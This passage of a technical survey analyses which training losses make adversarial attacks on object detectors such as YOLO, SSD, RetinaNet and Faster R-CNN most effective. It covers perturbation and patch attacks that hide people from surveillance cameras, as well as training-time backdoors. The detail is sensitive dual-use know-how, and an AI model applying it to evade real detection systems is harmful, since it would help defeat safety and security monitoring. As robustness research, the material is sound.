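| RetinaNet | Class | Class | Class and box-regression |
| Faster R-CNN | RPN objectness and head class | Head class | All four losses |
| Cascade R-CNN | RPN objectness and all three class losses | All three class losses | All eight losses |

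A vanishing attack that works by deleting annotations can't use YOLOv3's class loss. If the attacker deletes a car's annotation, no box on the car has a class target, so the class loss covers only the objects the attacker wants to keep. The objectness loss still covers the car's boxes, and a box's objectness limits its score for every class.

An attacker could still hide the car by keeping its annotation and raising the class loss, which lowers the "car" probability. However, this untargeted attack on one loss also raises the probabilities of the wrong classes, because their targets are 0, so the detector might still output the box with another label.

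In SSD and RetinaNet, deleting the car from the labels still leaves its boxes with a class target, which is the background class in SSD and zero for every class in RetinaNet. An attack that lowers the class loss therefore lowers the "car" score in both detectors.

RetinaNet's focal loss gives this attack a strong signal because it weights the largest errors most heavily, which focuses the attack on the car just as it focuses training on the worst errors. An anchor on the car with a "car" probability of 0.931 and a new target of 0 has a loss of about 1.7, while an easy background anchor with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of less than a millionth.

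SSD does something similar by selecting the background boxes with the highest loss. When an object is no longer on the list, boxes that still confidently predict it have a high loss, so SSD selects them first.

In Faster R-CNN, a vanishing attack can work at either stage. Lowering the objectness of regions on the car may keep them from reaching the head, and lowering the head's class loss makes the head reject the regions that still reach it. Attacking the head's class loss is more direct because the RPN's scores only rank regions. An attack on Cascade R-CNN needs all three class losses because the detector's final score combines all three heads.

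TOG's formula is harder to apply outside YOLOv3. It includes an objectness loss for every detector, but SSD has none, so an attack on SSD can only use the background part of the class loss. In Faster R-CNN, the objectness term would ordinarily mean the RPN's objectness loss, but it is unclear from the formula whether the attack also uses the head's background class.

A mislabeling attack uses the class losses and leaves out the objectness and box-regression losses, because the detector should still find an object in the same place. In SSD and in Faster R-CNN's head, the class loss also helps keep the box, because background is one of the softmax classes and raising the probability of "bus" lowers that of background as well as "car". YOLOv3's class loss doesn't help keep the box, because objectness is a separate output. The RPN's objectness loss can't help change a label, since it doesn't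 distinguish between object classes.

The same paper predicted that vanishing would be easier than mislabeling because background covers everything outside the 80 COCO classes. A changed image is therefore more likely to end up as background than as one particular class.

The untargeted attack uses every loss because any error counts as a success. However, the paper argues that as the number of losses grows, a pixel change is less likely to move all of them in the intended direction. If the directions were independent, they would match at half of the pixels for two losses, one in eight for four losses, and one in 128 for Cascade R-CNN's eight losses. Real losses are not independent, because they share backbone features, and the attack only has to raise their sum. Still, if one loss has a small gradient, the other losses can outweigh it at most pixels. The experiments did not consistently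 show that using more losses weakened the attack. On Faster R-CNN, the untargeted attack with all four losses disrupted the chosen object more often than the vanishing attack with two.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* does not include fabrication attacks. By TOG's logic, a fabrication attack would use the same losses as a vanishing attack, with the opposite sign. That works for YOLOv3's objectness loss, but in SSD it only lowers the background probability and does not determine which class replaces background.

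### Results on Pascal VOC

Chow and colleagues ran ten steps with a perturbation budget of about 8 and a step size of about 2. A pixel can therefore reach the edge of the budget in four steps, which leaves six for the attack to correct its direction.

The mislabeling attack chooses new labels in two ways. The most-likely variant uses the wrong class to which the detector gives the highest probability, and the least-likely variant uses the class with the lowest. In one image, SSD originally detected a person on a bicycle. Under the most-likely attack it detected a dog on a horse, and under the least-likely attack it labeled both objects as buses with at least 95 percent confidence.

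The table gives the mAP in percent that Chow and colleagues measured on the full Pascal VOC test set of 4,952 images. Darknet and MobileNet are two backbones for YOLOv3, and the number after SSD is the input's width and height in pixels.

| Detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most likely | Least likely | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
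| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 | 2.64 |

Every attack removed at least 92 percent of the original mAP. SSD kept the most under the vanishing attack, possibly because its class loss covers only selected background boxes. On COCO, the mAP of YOLOv3 with Darknet fell from 54.16 percent to between 0.41 and 5.43 percent, depending on the attack.

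The least-likely attack left a lower mAP than the most-likely attack on every detector, but it was less precise. It gave almost all objects a wrong label, yet fewer than 80 percent received the one the attacker had chosen. The most-likely attack gave only a small share of objects a wrong label other than the chosen one. An attacker who wants a specific label would therefore be wrong to choose the attack with the lower mAP.

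The least-likely label is probably harder to reach because its score starts much lower. In a softmax, the logit of a class with a probability of 0.04 is 8.3 higher than that of a class with a probability of 0.00001. The evidence is mixed, however. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* tested whether mislabeling succeeded more often when the new class started with a higher probability, after accounting for the detector's confidence in the original label. It did for RetinaNet, but the starting probability made no significant difference for SSD, Faster R-CNN or Cascade R-CNN, and for YOLOv3 mislabeling succeeded less often when the starting probability was higher.

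### What the near-zero scores say about loss choice

Attacking the objectness loss alone was enough to bring YOLOv3's mAP close to zero in ten steps, so an attacker doesn't need every loss to disable a detector. On YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN, the number of reported boxes changed as expected from each formula, at every confidence threshold that Chow and colleagues tried. These counts are better evidence than mAP that the attacks caused the intended errors.

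The scores don't show which loss is most effective, because the goal and the loss change together. Chow and colleagues did not, for example, run the vanishing attack on YOLOv3 once with the objectness loss and once with the class loss. The difference between 0.32 percent for vanishing and 3.15 percent for mislabeling could come from the loss, the annotations or the difficulty of the goal.

Comparing their two papers gives a rough idea of how much the choice of loss mattered for fabrication. On SSD512, the earlier fabrication attack, which raised the whole loss, left an mAP of 8.34 percent. The later one, which raised the objectness loss with an empty list, left 0.50 percent. Most of this improvement must have come from other changes in the set-up, because the later paper's untargeted attack used nearly the same formula as the earlier fabrication attack and left only 0.74 percent. On YOLOv3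 with Darknet, the corresponding values are 1.41, 0.25 and 0.56 percent.

Attacks with other combinations of losses reach similar scores. AFOG's formula has class and box-regression terms but no objectness term. Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG, with the same perturbation budget as TOG, reduces mAP to 0.50 percent on SSD300 and to between 2 and 3 percent on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. In Chow and colleagues' tests, DAG, an older attack that uses only class scores, reduced mAP to 3.56 percent on Faster R-CNN, compared with 2.64 percent for untargeted TOG. These attacks also differ in other ways, such as the number of steps, so the small gaps between them can't be attributed to the losses.

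The differences between attack goals are larger when an attack doesn't bring the detector's mAP close to zero. Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on twelve transformer-based detectors. On one of them, DETA, mAP fell from 62.9 percent to 25.6 percent under the untargeted version, 3.7 percent under the vanishing version and 4.3 percent under the fabrication version. All three versions use the same two loss terms, so the difference comes from the annotations and from whether the attack moves predictions towards or away from them. On the smaller DETR-R50, the untargeted version was the strongest, leaving an mAP of 4.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for vanishing and 9.8 percent for fabrication.

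Which attack lowers mAP most can also depend on the dataset. When Chow and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 on Pascal VOC, fabrication left the lowest mAP. On COCO, fabrication left an mAP of 1.46 percent, compared with 0.41 percent for vanishing and 0.76 percent for least-likely mislabeling. A test of loss choice would have to vary the loss while keeping the goal, annotations and budget fixed. The budget would also have to be small enough that the weaker attacks leave the detector partly working.

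## Attacks on the objectness loss of YOLO

YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 multiply the objectness score into every class score, so a low objectness score lowers the scores of all classes. The objectness loss also covers boxes with and without objects, whereas the box regression and classification losses cover only boxes matched to an object.

In 2022, Choi and Tian measured how much this matters on YOLOv4 by attacking each of its three losses separately and then all three together, with the same annotations and perturbation budgets each time. YOLOv4 is old, and YOLOv8 no longer has an objectness score, but few other experiments separate the losses so cleanly.

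### Four attacks on YOLOv4

Choi and Tian used two collections of street images. KITTI has 7,481 annotated images with three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and they held out half of the images for testing. COCO_traffic is the subset of COCO with eight traffic classes, such as bus and stop sign, and has 3,028 test images. All four attacks were untargeted, since each raised its own loss computed from the true annotations. They ran each attack once with a single step and once with ten PGD steps of size 1.

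The table gives the mAP points that YOLOv4 lost at ε = 8.

| Test | mAP without attack | Objectness loss | All three losses | Box-regression loss | Class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, ten steps | 80.10 | 55.83 | 55.48 | 10.66 | 9.59 |
| KITTI, one step | 80.10 | 27.31 | 22.04 | 10.44 | 9.65 |
| COCO_traffic, ten steps | 66.10 | 47.08 | 46.88 | 3.24 | 3.58 |
| COCO_traffic, one step | 66.10 | 12.45 | 12.33 | 3.30 | 3.22 |

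Attacking the objectness loss did the most damage in all four tests. Attacking the sum of all three losses did nearly as much damage after ten steps, but that sum includes the objectness loss.

The paper's abstract reports that the objectness attack is "45.17%" more effective than the others on KITTI and 43.50% more effective on COCO_traffic. These figures are differences in mAP points, not percentages, between the objectness attack and the stronger of the other two attacks. On KITTI, the objectness attack lowered mAP by 55.83 points, about 5 times the 10.66 points removed by the box-regression attack. On COCO_traffic, it lowered mAP by 47.08 points, about 13 times the 3.58 points removed by the class attack.

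The ratio is even larger at small perturbation budgets. With ε = 2 and ten steps on KITTI, YOLOv4 lost 42.64 points under the objectness attack, 1.22 under the box-regression attack and 0.87 under the class attack. Raising ε from 2 to 8 added only 13 points to the damage from the objectness attack.

### Why the class loss did so little

Ten attack steps normally raise a loss much further than one step. On KITTI, using ten steps instead of one doubled the drop in accuracy from the objectness attack but barely changed the drop from the class and box-regression attacks. The class attack lowered accuracy by 9.65 points with one step and 9.59 with ten.

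One possible reason is that neighbouring boxes on a car have no class loss, so they may still predict "car" after the attack has ruined the matched box. The class loss could then keep rising without changing the output much.

The shape of the loss may also matter. When an attack raises the cross-entropy for the true label, the weight on that label's logit is 1 − p, where p is the label's predicted probability. A car with a probability of 0.98 has a weight of 0.02, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. At first, the attack therefore puts the most weight on objects detected with low confidence. An attack towards a false label does the opposite, giving the 0.98 car a weight of 0.98.

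It is also possible that much of the 10-point loss had little to do with the direction of the gradient. The class and box-regression attacks did almost the same damage at every budget, for example 3.15 and 3.20 points with one step at ε = 4. Random noise of the same size might have done similar damage, but Choi and Tian do not report testing this.

Choi and Tian tested only attacks that raise the class loss for true labels, so their result doesn't show that YOLO's class scores are hard to attack. TOG's mislabeling attacks, whose gradient comes mainly from the class terms at first, cut YOLOv3's mAP to about 3 percent on Pascal VOC at a similar budget. But those attacks lowered the whole loss for false labels, and they were tested on a different detector and dataset, so the difference in results has several possible causes.

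### False objects, not missing ones

Like TOG's untargeted attack, Choi and Tian's objectness attack lowers the objectness of matched boxes and raises that of background boxes.

The background boxes have far more influence on the gradient than the matched boxes. In the example of a car and a pedestrian with 10,647 candidates, suppose each matched box has an objectness of 0.95 and each background box has 0.001. The two matched boxes then have a weight of 0.05 each, or 0.1 in total, while the background boxes total about 10.6. YOLOv4's loss can reduce the weight of background boxes, but even at half weight they would outweigh the matched boxes by about 50 to 1.

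The example images fit this calculation. Choi and Tian show one image from each dataset, and in both, the objectness attack produced many false boxes, far more than the class and box-regression attacks did. The objectness attack is therefore closer to TOG's fabrication attack than to its vanishing attack.

The drop of 55.83 points therefore doesn't measure how many cars the detector missed. A false box lowers average precision only if it ranks above correct boxes, so some of the 24 points that remained on KITTI may come from cars whose boxes still ranked above the false ones. Choi and Tian don't report how many objects the detector missed or how many false ones it detected, so their experiment doesn't show whether the attack would make a car disappear.

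### Do the gradients overlap?

Choi and Tian attribute the strength of the objectness attack to the directions of the gradients. They used each loss to generate many adversarial versions of one KITTI image and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane so that similar points lie close together. The points from the objectness loss partly overlapped those from each of the other two losses, but the points from those two losses did not overlap each other. They conclude that an objectness attack has a better chance of damaging all three outputs at once.

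The plot is weak evidence for this. t-SNE preserves close neighbours but can distort the distances between groups, and changing its settings can move groups together or apart. The figure also covers only one image, which Choi and Tian call typical. They accept in a footnote that the gap between the class and box-regression points doesn't rule out an attack that damages both.

The paper does not report the number of pixels at which two gradients have the same sign, or how much the class and box-regression losses rise during an objectness attack. Either measurement would be a direct test.

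The one-step results give some indirect evidence of how often the three gradients agree in sign. If they agreed at most pixels, adding the class and box-regression losses to the objectness loss would change few signs and barely weaken the attack. Adding them weakened it by only 0.12 points on COCO_traffic, but by 5.27 on KITTI. This difference supports Choi and Tian's suggestion elsewhere in the paper that the gradients conflict more on KITTI. It also means the objectness gradient differed in sign from the summed gradient at enough pixels to matter.

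They also mention a simpler explanation, that the class and box outputs depend heavily on the objectness estimate. This dependence would make the objectness attack strong even if its gradient had nothing in common with those of the class and box losses.

### Objectness and class scores in patch attacks

Patch attacks are a second way to compare the losses. A patch covers only part of the image, but its pixels can take any value instead of staying within a small ε of the original. The attacker usually optimizes one patch over many images, and the patch has to work on people or cars it was not fitted to.

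Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, compared three objectives on YOLOv2, which has an objectness score and a set of class probabilities for each box. One patch minimized the highest objectness in the image, another the probability of "person", and a third the product of the two. They inserted each patch digitally into the Inria test images, a collection of pedestrian photographs, and counted the share of people that YOLOv2 still found:

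| Patch | People still found (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Class probability | 77.58 |
| Objectness × class probability | 39.31 |
| Objectness | 26.46 |

The baseline is 100 percent because the detector's own output served as the annotations. The share of people hidden was only 10 percentage points higher with the class patch than with random noise, but 61 points higher with the objectness patch.

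This experiment supports Choi and Tian's ranking and is easier to interpret, because all the attacks had the same goal of making the detector miss people. It also includes the noise control that the YOLOv4 experiment lacked.

Thys and colleagues noticed that minimizing the class probability tended to make the detector assign a person to another class. One of their patches that minimized the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labeled it as one. This is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants no box at all. They also expected such patches to transfer poorly to detectors trained without that class. The change of class may not explain the 77.58 percent, however, because it should have lowered that figure if a person labeled as a teddy bear counts as missed. The paper doesn't specify how such cases are counted.

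The product of objectness o and class probability p has a related problem, which is that its gradient is larger for the logit of whichever score is already lower. The derivative of o · p is o · p · (1 − o) with respect to the objectness logit and o · p · (1 − p) with respect to the class logit. If p has fallen to 0.5 and o is still 0.95, the gradient for the class logit is ten times as large as the gradient for the objectness logit. Further steps then mostly lower the class probability, and objectness stays high enough that the box can still be detected as another class.

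Wu and colleagues used a different penalty, summed over all candidate boxes:

L = Σ max(s + 1, 0)²

Here s is a box's raw score, and a positive score means that the detector sees an object. The loss has a derivative of 8 at a score of 3, 1 at a score of −0.5, and 0 at any score below −1, so it does not train the patch to lower scores that are already well below the threshold. Minimizing only the highest score, as Thys and colleagues did, gives a gradient from one box per image at a time.

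With this penalty, a patch optimized on YOLOv2 lowered its average precision for people from 63.6 to 10.7 percent, while a plain grey patch lowered it to 48.0. On YOLOv3, the corresponding patch lowered it from 81.6 to 17.8 percent, while a grey patch lowered it to 65.6. The attack works, but these results don't show whether objectness is the better target. Wu and colleagues call s an objectness score, but for one-stage detectors they define it as the strength of the "person" class, and they did not test the two scores separately.

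Wu and colleagues found that a patch optimized on one class also suppresses others. On Pascal VOC, the person patch lowered average precision for buses from 82.9 to 13.5 percent, while the patch optimized on buses lowered it to 18.4. The grey patch lowered it to 26.9, so covering part of the bus accounts for much of the drop. They suggest that the person patch affects so many classes because people appear alongside most of them. An attack on a score that all classes share would also suppress many classes.

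### Combining the scores with IoU

Most later patch attacks also target objectness. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* lists eight attacks that followed Thys and colleagues. Four minimize objectness, two minimize the product of objectness and class probability, and two minimize class probability, one of them together with IoU.

The paper's own attack, P3A, also includes the overlap between the predicted box and the person's original box in its loss. For each image, it takes the ten boxes with the highest product of objectness and "person" probability, multiplies each product by the box's IoU with the largest person in the image, and minimizes the highest result. The attack can therefore lower the loss by reducing a box's confidence or by moving the box away from the person.

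In a pilot experiment, minimizing IoU alone reduced the overlap to about 0.6 but left the confidence high enough for the detector to keep reporting the person. An ablation on YOLOv3 compared IoU alone, IoU with class probability, IoU with objectness, and the product of all three, which worked best. The ablation didn't include objectness and class probability without IoU, so it can't isolate what IoU adds.

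The closest comparison is with T-SEA, an earlier attack that minimizes objectness alone and is otherwise trained in much the same way. The paper reports mAP and the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box. The figures below are averages over eight datasets, with each patch tested on the detector it was optimized on.

| Detector | mAP, T-SEA | mAP, P3A | Images with a missed person, T-SEA (%) | Images with a missed person, P3A (%) |
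|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.71 | 12.83 | 67.18 | 71.28 |
| YOLOv3 | 35.07 | 22.30 | 58.36 | 60.38 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.83 | 3.21 | 80.09 | 75.34 |
| YOLOv4 | 65.37 | 62.58 | 23.78 | 25.68 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 43.16 | 32.39 | 51.29 | 68.98 |
| YOLOv5 | 64.10 | 54.40 | 40.77 | 45.29 |

P3A lowered mAP on every detector, but its effect on missed people was less consistent. On YOLOv3, mAP fell by another 13 points while complete misses rose by only 2 points. On YOLOv3-tiny, complete misses became rarer even though mAP fell. Lowering IoU can leave a person detected in fragments, which hurts mAP without hiding the person. P3A also pads some training images to make people smaller relative to the image, so even the large gain on YOLOv4-tiny may not come from the loss.

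### YOLO versions without an objectness score

YOLOv8, which Ultralytics released in 2023, has no objectness output. *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) describes separate branches for class and box position, with no independent objectness branch. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) adds that the model has no anchors and predicts boxes and confidences directly for points on the feature map. Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) explain in *TACO* that the new design removed the objectness score because it was redundant.

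Other descriptions of YOLOv8 don't match this design. *What is YOLOv8* (2024) lists an objectness loss as one of the model's three losses, and the classroom paper mentions a "confidence loss" shortly after describing the missing branch. Both mentions are probably left over from accounts of earlier versions.

You can't tell from the version number alone whether a YOLO detector has an objectness score. Ultralytics reissued older models with the new output design, under names such as YOLOv3u and YOLOv5Xu, and Dimitriu and colleagues point out that these have no objectness score either. An attack on "YOLOv3" may therefore involve the 2018 loss or a quite different one, depending on the software. YOLO11, the 2024 successor to YOLOv8, also has no objectness score.

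YOLOv8's class loss covers every grid point, and the target is zero for every class where there is no object, as in RetinaNet. A vanishing attack can therefore use the class loss on YOLOv8 as it does on RetinaNet.

### Attacks on YOLOv8

Dimitriu and colleagues attacked YOLOv8 by optimizing the surface pattern of a truck in computer-generated images. Their loss lowers both the class confidence of boxes on the truck and the IoU between those boxes and the truck's true box. They found that lowering IoU helped reduce the confidence further, although IoU alone was useless in P3A's pilot experiment.

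The attack chooses boxes by dividing the overlap by the area of the predicted box, instead of by the combined area as IoU does. Suppose the truck's box measures 200 by 100 pixels and the detector predicts a box of 50 by 80 pixels inside it, around the cab. The IoU is only 0.2, but the whole predicted box lies on the truck, so the ratio is 1 and the attack includes the box. The attack can therefore suppress small boxes that might otherwise remain as detections of parts of the truck. On unseen test images, the detector's average precision for the truck was about 1 percent.

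*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) attacks YOLOv8 by increasing its whole training loss. On COCO, mAP fell from 25.04 to 0.06 percent for the smallest version and from 40.02 to 0.05 percent for the largest. The paper's formula includes an objectness loss, but YOLOv8 has none, so the gradient must have come from the class and box-regression losses. The paper reports no separate tests of those two losses.

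Their attack changes only pixels inside the detected boxes, whereas Choi and Tian changed the whole image, which may explain why raising the loss had a different result. In one of their examples, the detector first gave objects the wrong labels and by the 90th step reported nothing above a confidence of 0.5. An image with overlapping objects took about 580 steps. The method also has no fixed ε and uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so its near-zero scores don't show that YOLOv8 is weaker than YOLOv4.

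In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) ran experiments closer to the earlier TOG ones. They trained 42 detectors on images of ships, using Ultralytics versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and attacked each detector with images made for each of the 42. All 1,764 attacks used TOG's fabrication method, with ε = 8 and ten steps of 2. Images made for a detector generally did the most damage to that same detector. This was also true of YOLOv8 models, which have no objectness output, so fabrication doesn't need one.

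However, the experiment used one class for all types of ship, so YOLOv8's class score, like objectness, measured only whether a ship was present. The experiment therefore can't show whether fabrication becomes harder when an attack has to work through 80 separate class scores.

Patches made for older detectors also have some effect on newer ones. In the P3A experiments, T-SEA's patch, optimized to lower YOLOv3's objectness, caused YOLOv8 to miss a person completely in 35 percent of images and YOLO11 in 48 percent. P3A's patch raised these figures to 41 and 52 percent. Some of these misses would have happened with any patch, since random noise caused complete misses in 16 to 23 percent of images on the older detectors. The remaining misses suggest that patterns which lower objectness in YOLOv3 also lower the "person" score in detectors that have no objectness score.

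## Attacks on class losses that include background

In SSD, RetinaNet and the second stage of Faster R-CNN, the class loss trains the detector to classify some boxes as background. An attacker can therefore treat making an object disappear as mislabeling it as background. *BadDet+* makes this argument about attacks planted during training, for detectors with and without an explicit background class.

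### The softmax gradient towards background

SSD's class loss for one box is −log p_t, where t is the target class. Because p_t is the target's e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all classes, this equals

L = −z_t + log Σ e^(z_k)

The derivative of the second term with respect to a logit z_c is p_c, and the first term subtracts 1 for the target's own logit. So

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where y_c is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others.

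The table applies this to the earlier example of an SSD box on a car. A positive number means the attack pushes the logit up.

| Logit | Probability | Lower the loss for "background" | Lower the loss for "bus" | Raise the loss for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.931 | −0.931 | −0.931 | −0.069 |
| Background | 0.060 | +0.940 | −0.060 | +0.060 |
| "Bus" | 0.005 | −0.005 | +0.995 | +0.005 |
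| All others | 0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.004 |

The vanishing attack (third column) and the mislabeling attack (fourth column) push "car" down equally hard. They differ in which logit they push up.

The last column shows an untargeted attack, which has no chosen label. It divides the upward push among the wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities, so background gets 0.060 of the total 0.069, or 87 percent. This attack would probably make the detector miss the car. If background and "bus" swapped probabilities, it would probably make the detector label the car as a bus.

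### Why SSD keeps more mAP under TOG's vanishing attack

In both of their papers, Chow and colleagues found that SSD kept more of its mAP than YOLOv3 when the attack tried to remove objects. The earlier paper also tested a universal object-vanishing attack, which adds the same perturbation to every image. They optimized this perturbation on 12,800 training images. The table gives the remaining mAP in percent on Pascal VOC.

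| Detector | Vanishing, earlier paper | Vanishing, later paper | Universal vanishing, earlier paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 0.31 | 0.32 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.58 | 0.36 | 20.44 |
| SSD300 | 5.58 | 5.54 | 31.80 |
| SSD512 | 9.90 | 6.23 | 46.17 |

SSD's resistance is specific to attacks that push boxes towards background. Mislabeling and untargeted attacks left it with lower mAP than vanishing did. Mislabeling, like vanishing, works through the class loss, so the gradient of that loss does reach the pixels.

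Neither paper gives a formula for a detector without an objectness loss, so it is uncertain which loss the attack lowers on SSD. The attack can use only the background part of the class loss. It also needs its own rule for choosing background boxes, because the published SSD loss is zero when the list of objects is empty. Some SSD implementations keep a fixed number of background boxes, such as 100, when no box matches an object.

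Chow and colleagues don't explain the result or report an experiment that would. One possible explanation is that this selection leaves some boxes out. Suppose 150 boxes on the car and the pedestrian predict an object and the loss keeps the worst 100. The other 50 have no influence on that step, whereas YOLOv3's objectness loss covers all 10,647 boxes at every step. Rerunning the attack with every SSD box in the loss would test this hypothesis.

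The way mAP is measured may also explain why SSD's mAP is higher under vanishing than under mislabeling. If the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, a box that falls below the reporting threshold can still count as correct as long as no false box scores higher, whereas a mislabeled box is wrong at any score. This would explain the gap between SSD and YOLOv3 only if the evaluation kept lower-scoring boxes for SSD than for YOLOv3, which is possible because Chow and colleagues used each detector's default settings.

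Early stopping is a less likely cause. The attack in the earlier paper ends as soon as it reaches its goal, which could leave weak boxes just below the reporting threshold. But in the later paper, the vanishing attack on SSD300 took 0.36 seconds per image, and the fabrication and mislabeling attacks took 0.37, so all three probably ran for about the same number of steps.

SSD512's result also changed from 9.90 to 6.23 percent between the papers, although the two vanishing formulas should be the same loss on SSD. Some other difference in the set-up must explain those 3.7 points, and such differences could also explain part of the gap to YOLOv3.

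### The focal-loss gradient towards background

A vanishing attack on RetinaNet has to lower each object class separately. For one class with probability p and a target of 0, the focal loss with γ = 2 and a background weight of 0.75 is

FL = −0.75 · p² · log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is 0.75 · [p²/(1 − p) − 2p · log(1 − p)]. The sigmoid's own derivative is p(1 − p), and multiplying the two gives the gradient for the logit:

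∂FL/∂z = 0.75 · [p³ − 2p²(1 − p) · log(1 − p)]

For plain cross-entropy with the same target, the gradient is simply p.

| Probability p | Cross-entropy gradient | Focal-loss gradient | Focal as a share of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000002 | 0.02% |

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the focal gradient is about 2.25p³. Halving a low probability therefore divides the focal gradient by eight but only halves the cross-entropy gradient.

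The weighting matters because all the anchors in an image share the same pixels. Suppose one anchor gives the car a probability of 0.9 and another gives the pedestrian 0.3. The car's anchor has 3 times the weight of the pedestrian's under cross-entropy and about 15 times under the focal loss. If the two anchors' gradients would change a pixel in opposite directions, the car's anchor will usually determine the direction.

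The same happens among the anchors on a single object. If 20 weaker anchors on the car have a probability of 0.1 each, their combined weight is 2.0 under cross-entropy, more than the 0.9 anchor's, but 0.04 under the focal loss. With the focal loss, the attack therefore starts with the most confident anchor and gives the rest almost no weight, although an anchor at 0.1 still produces a box because RetinaNet's evaluation threshold is only 0.05.

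The focal loss also helps the attacker, because it gives easy background anchors very little weight. In an image with 8 million class probabilities of 0.01 on background and 50 car anchors at 0.9, the car anchors get about 70 percent of the total weight under the focal loss and less than 0.1 percent under cross-entropy.

### What a signed step ignores

PGD's signed step discards the overall size of the gradient, so RetinaNet's weak gradients do not necessarily make it hard to attack. If a single logit determined the loss, the focal loss and cross-entropy would produce exactly the same attack, unless the computer rounded the smaller gradient to zero.

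The focal loss can change a signed attack only by changing how much each logit counts relative to the others. Suppose that raising a pixel's value raises the car logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the pedestrian logit at a rate of 5, and that the car and pedestrian probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel is then 0.9 · 1 − 0.3 · 5 = −0.6, so the vanishing attack raises the pixel. With the focal loss, the derivative is 0.83 · 1 − 0.054 · 5 = +0.56, so the attack lowers it.

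The balance also shifts as the attack proceeds. Once the score of the car's anchor has fallen to 0.1, the pedestrian's anchor, at 0.3, has about 25 times as much weight, and further steps may let the car's score rise again. An attack with few steps could end with both objects still above the threshold. This shifting balance, unlike weak gradients alone, is a possible reason for RetinaNet's resistance in some experiments.

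The gradient's overall size matters more in attacks that don't take its sign, though many of these rescale it first. DAG divides the gradient by its largest entry, and RAP, an attack on the first stage of Faster R-CNN, divides it by its length, as Chow and colleagues describe. Both keep the relative sizes of the pixel changes but discard the overall scale.

A direct test would attack the same trained RetinaNet twice, once with the focal loss and once with cross-entropy. The attacker can use either loss, regardless of which one the detector was trained with.

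### Related evidence from backdoor attacks

The closest evidence comes from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker interferes with training so that a small mark on an object later causes an error. *BadDet+* tested several such attacks with a blue square as the mark. On COCO, an older attack that relabels marked objects in the training data made three detectors report the attacker's class for more than 99 percent of marked objects. When an attack instead deleted the marked objects' annotations, FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, missed only 35 percent of marked objects, and Faster R-CNN missed only 40 percent. DINO, a transformer-based detector, missed 97 percent.

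The paper suggests that background boxes weaken the signal for making an object disappear. When an attacker deletes an annotation, the object's boxes join the huge number of background boxes and contribute only a small share of the gradient. Relabeling the object instead keeps its boxes among the few that match an annotation.

Vanishing is usually easier than mislabeling when the attack targets a detector that is already trained, which is the opposite of the order for backdoors. The dilution argument may not apply to these attacks, because PGD only needs to change one image enough to shift existing scores, whereas a backdoor requires the network to learn a new association during training.

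*BadDet+* also attributes some differences between detectors to their class losses. The focal loss in FCOS and DINO only slightly penalizes a modest remaining probability for the original label. The binary cross-entropy in YOLOv5 penalizes it much more, which would help a mislabeling attack remove that label. This is consistent with the gradients above, where the focal loss gradient at a probability of 0.1 is only 2 percent of the cross-entropy gradient.

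However, the detectors also differ in how many predictions they match to each object. The table shows how often the original label remained after the relabeling attack on traffic signs, averaged over three fixed positions of the mark. The matching column is based on the paper's description.

| Detector | Class loss | Predictions matched to each object | Original label still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
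| YOLOv5 | Binary cross-entropy | One | 3.14 |
| DINO | Focal loss | One | 5.77 |
| FCOS | Focal loss | Several | 34.46 |
| Faster R-CNN | Softmax cross-entropy | Several | 85.74 |

Differences in matching fit these results better than differences in loss. The attack worked almost equally well on the two detectors with one match per object, even though their losses differ, and the original label survived most often on a detector with cross-entropy. *BadDet+* discusses both factors but doesn't compare different losses on the same detector.

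The paper's own attack adds a penalty to training for every predicted box that overlaps a marked object and still gives it the original label:

−log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the logit of the original class and τ is a threshold. The gradient is σ(z − τ), which equals the cross-entropy gradient towards background when τ = 0. With this penalty, 97 to 98.5 percent of marked objects disappeared on all three COCO detectors. The penalty helped on Faster R-CNN, which already uses cross-entropy, as well as on FCOS, so the gain can't come only from replacing a weak focal gradient. Covering every overlapping box may matter more.

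Weak gradients are also more likely to be a problem in training than in PGD, because an ordinary training step depends on the size of the gradient, while a signed PGD step uses only its sign.

### Detection transformers and the "no object" label

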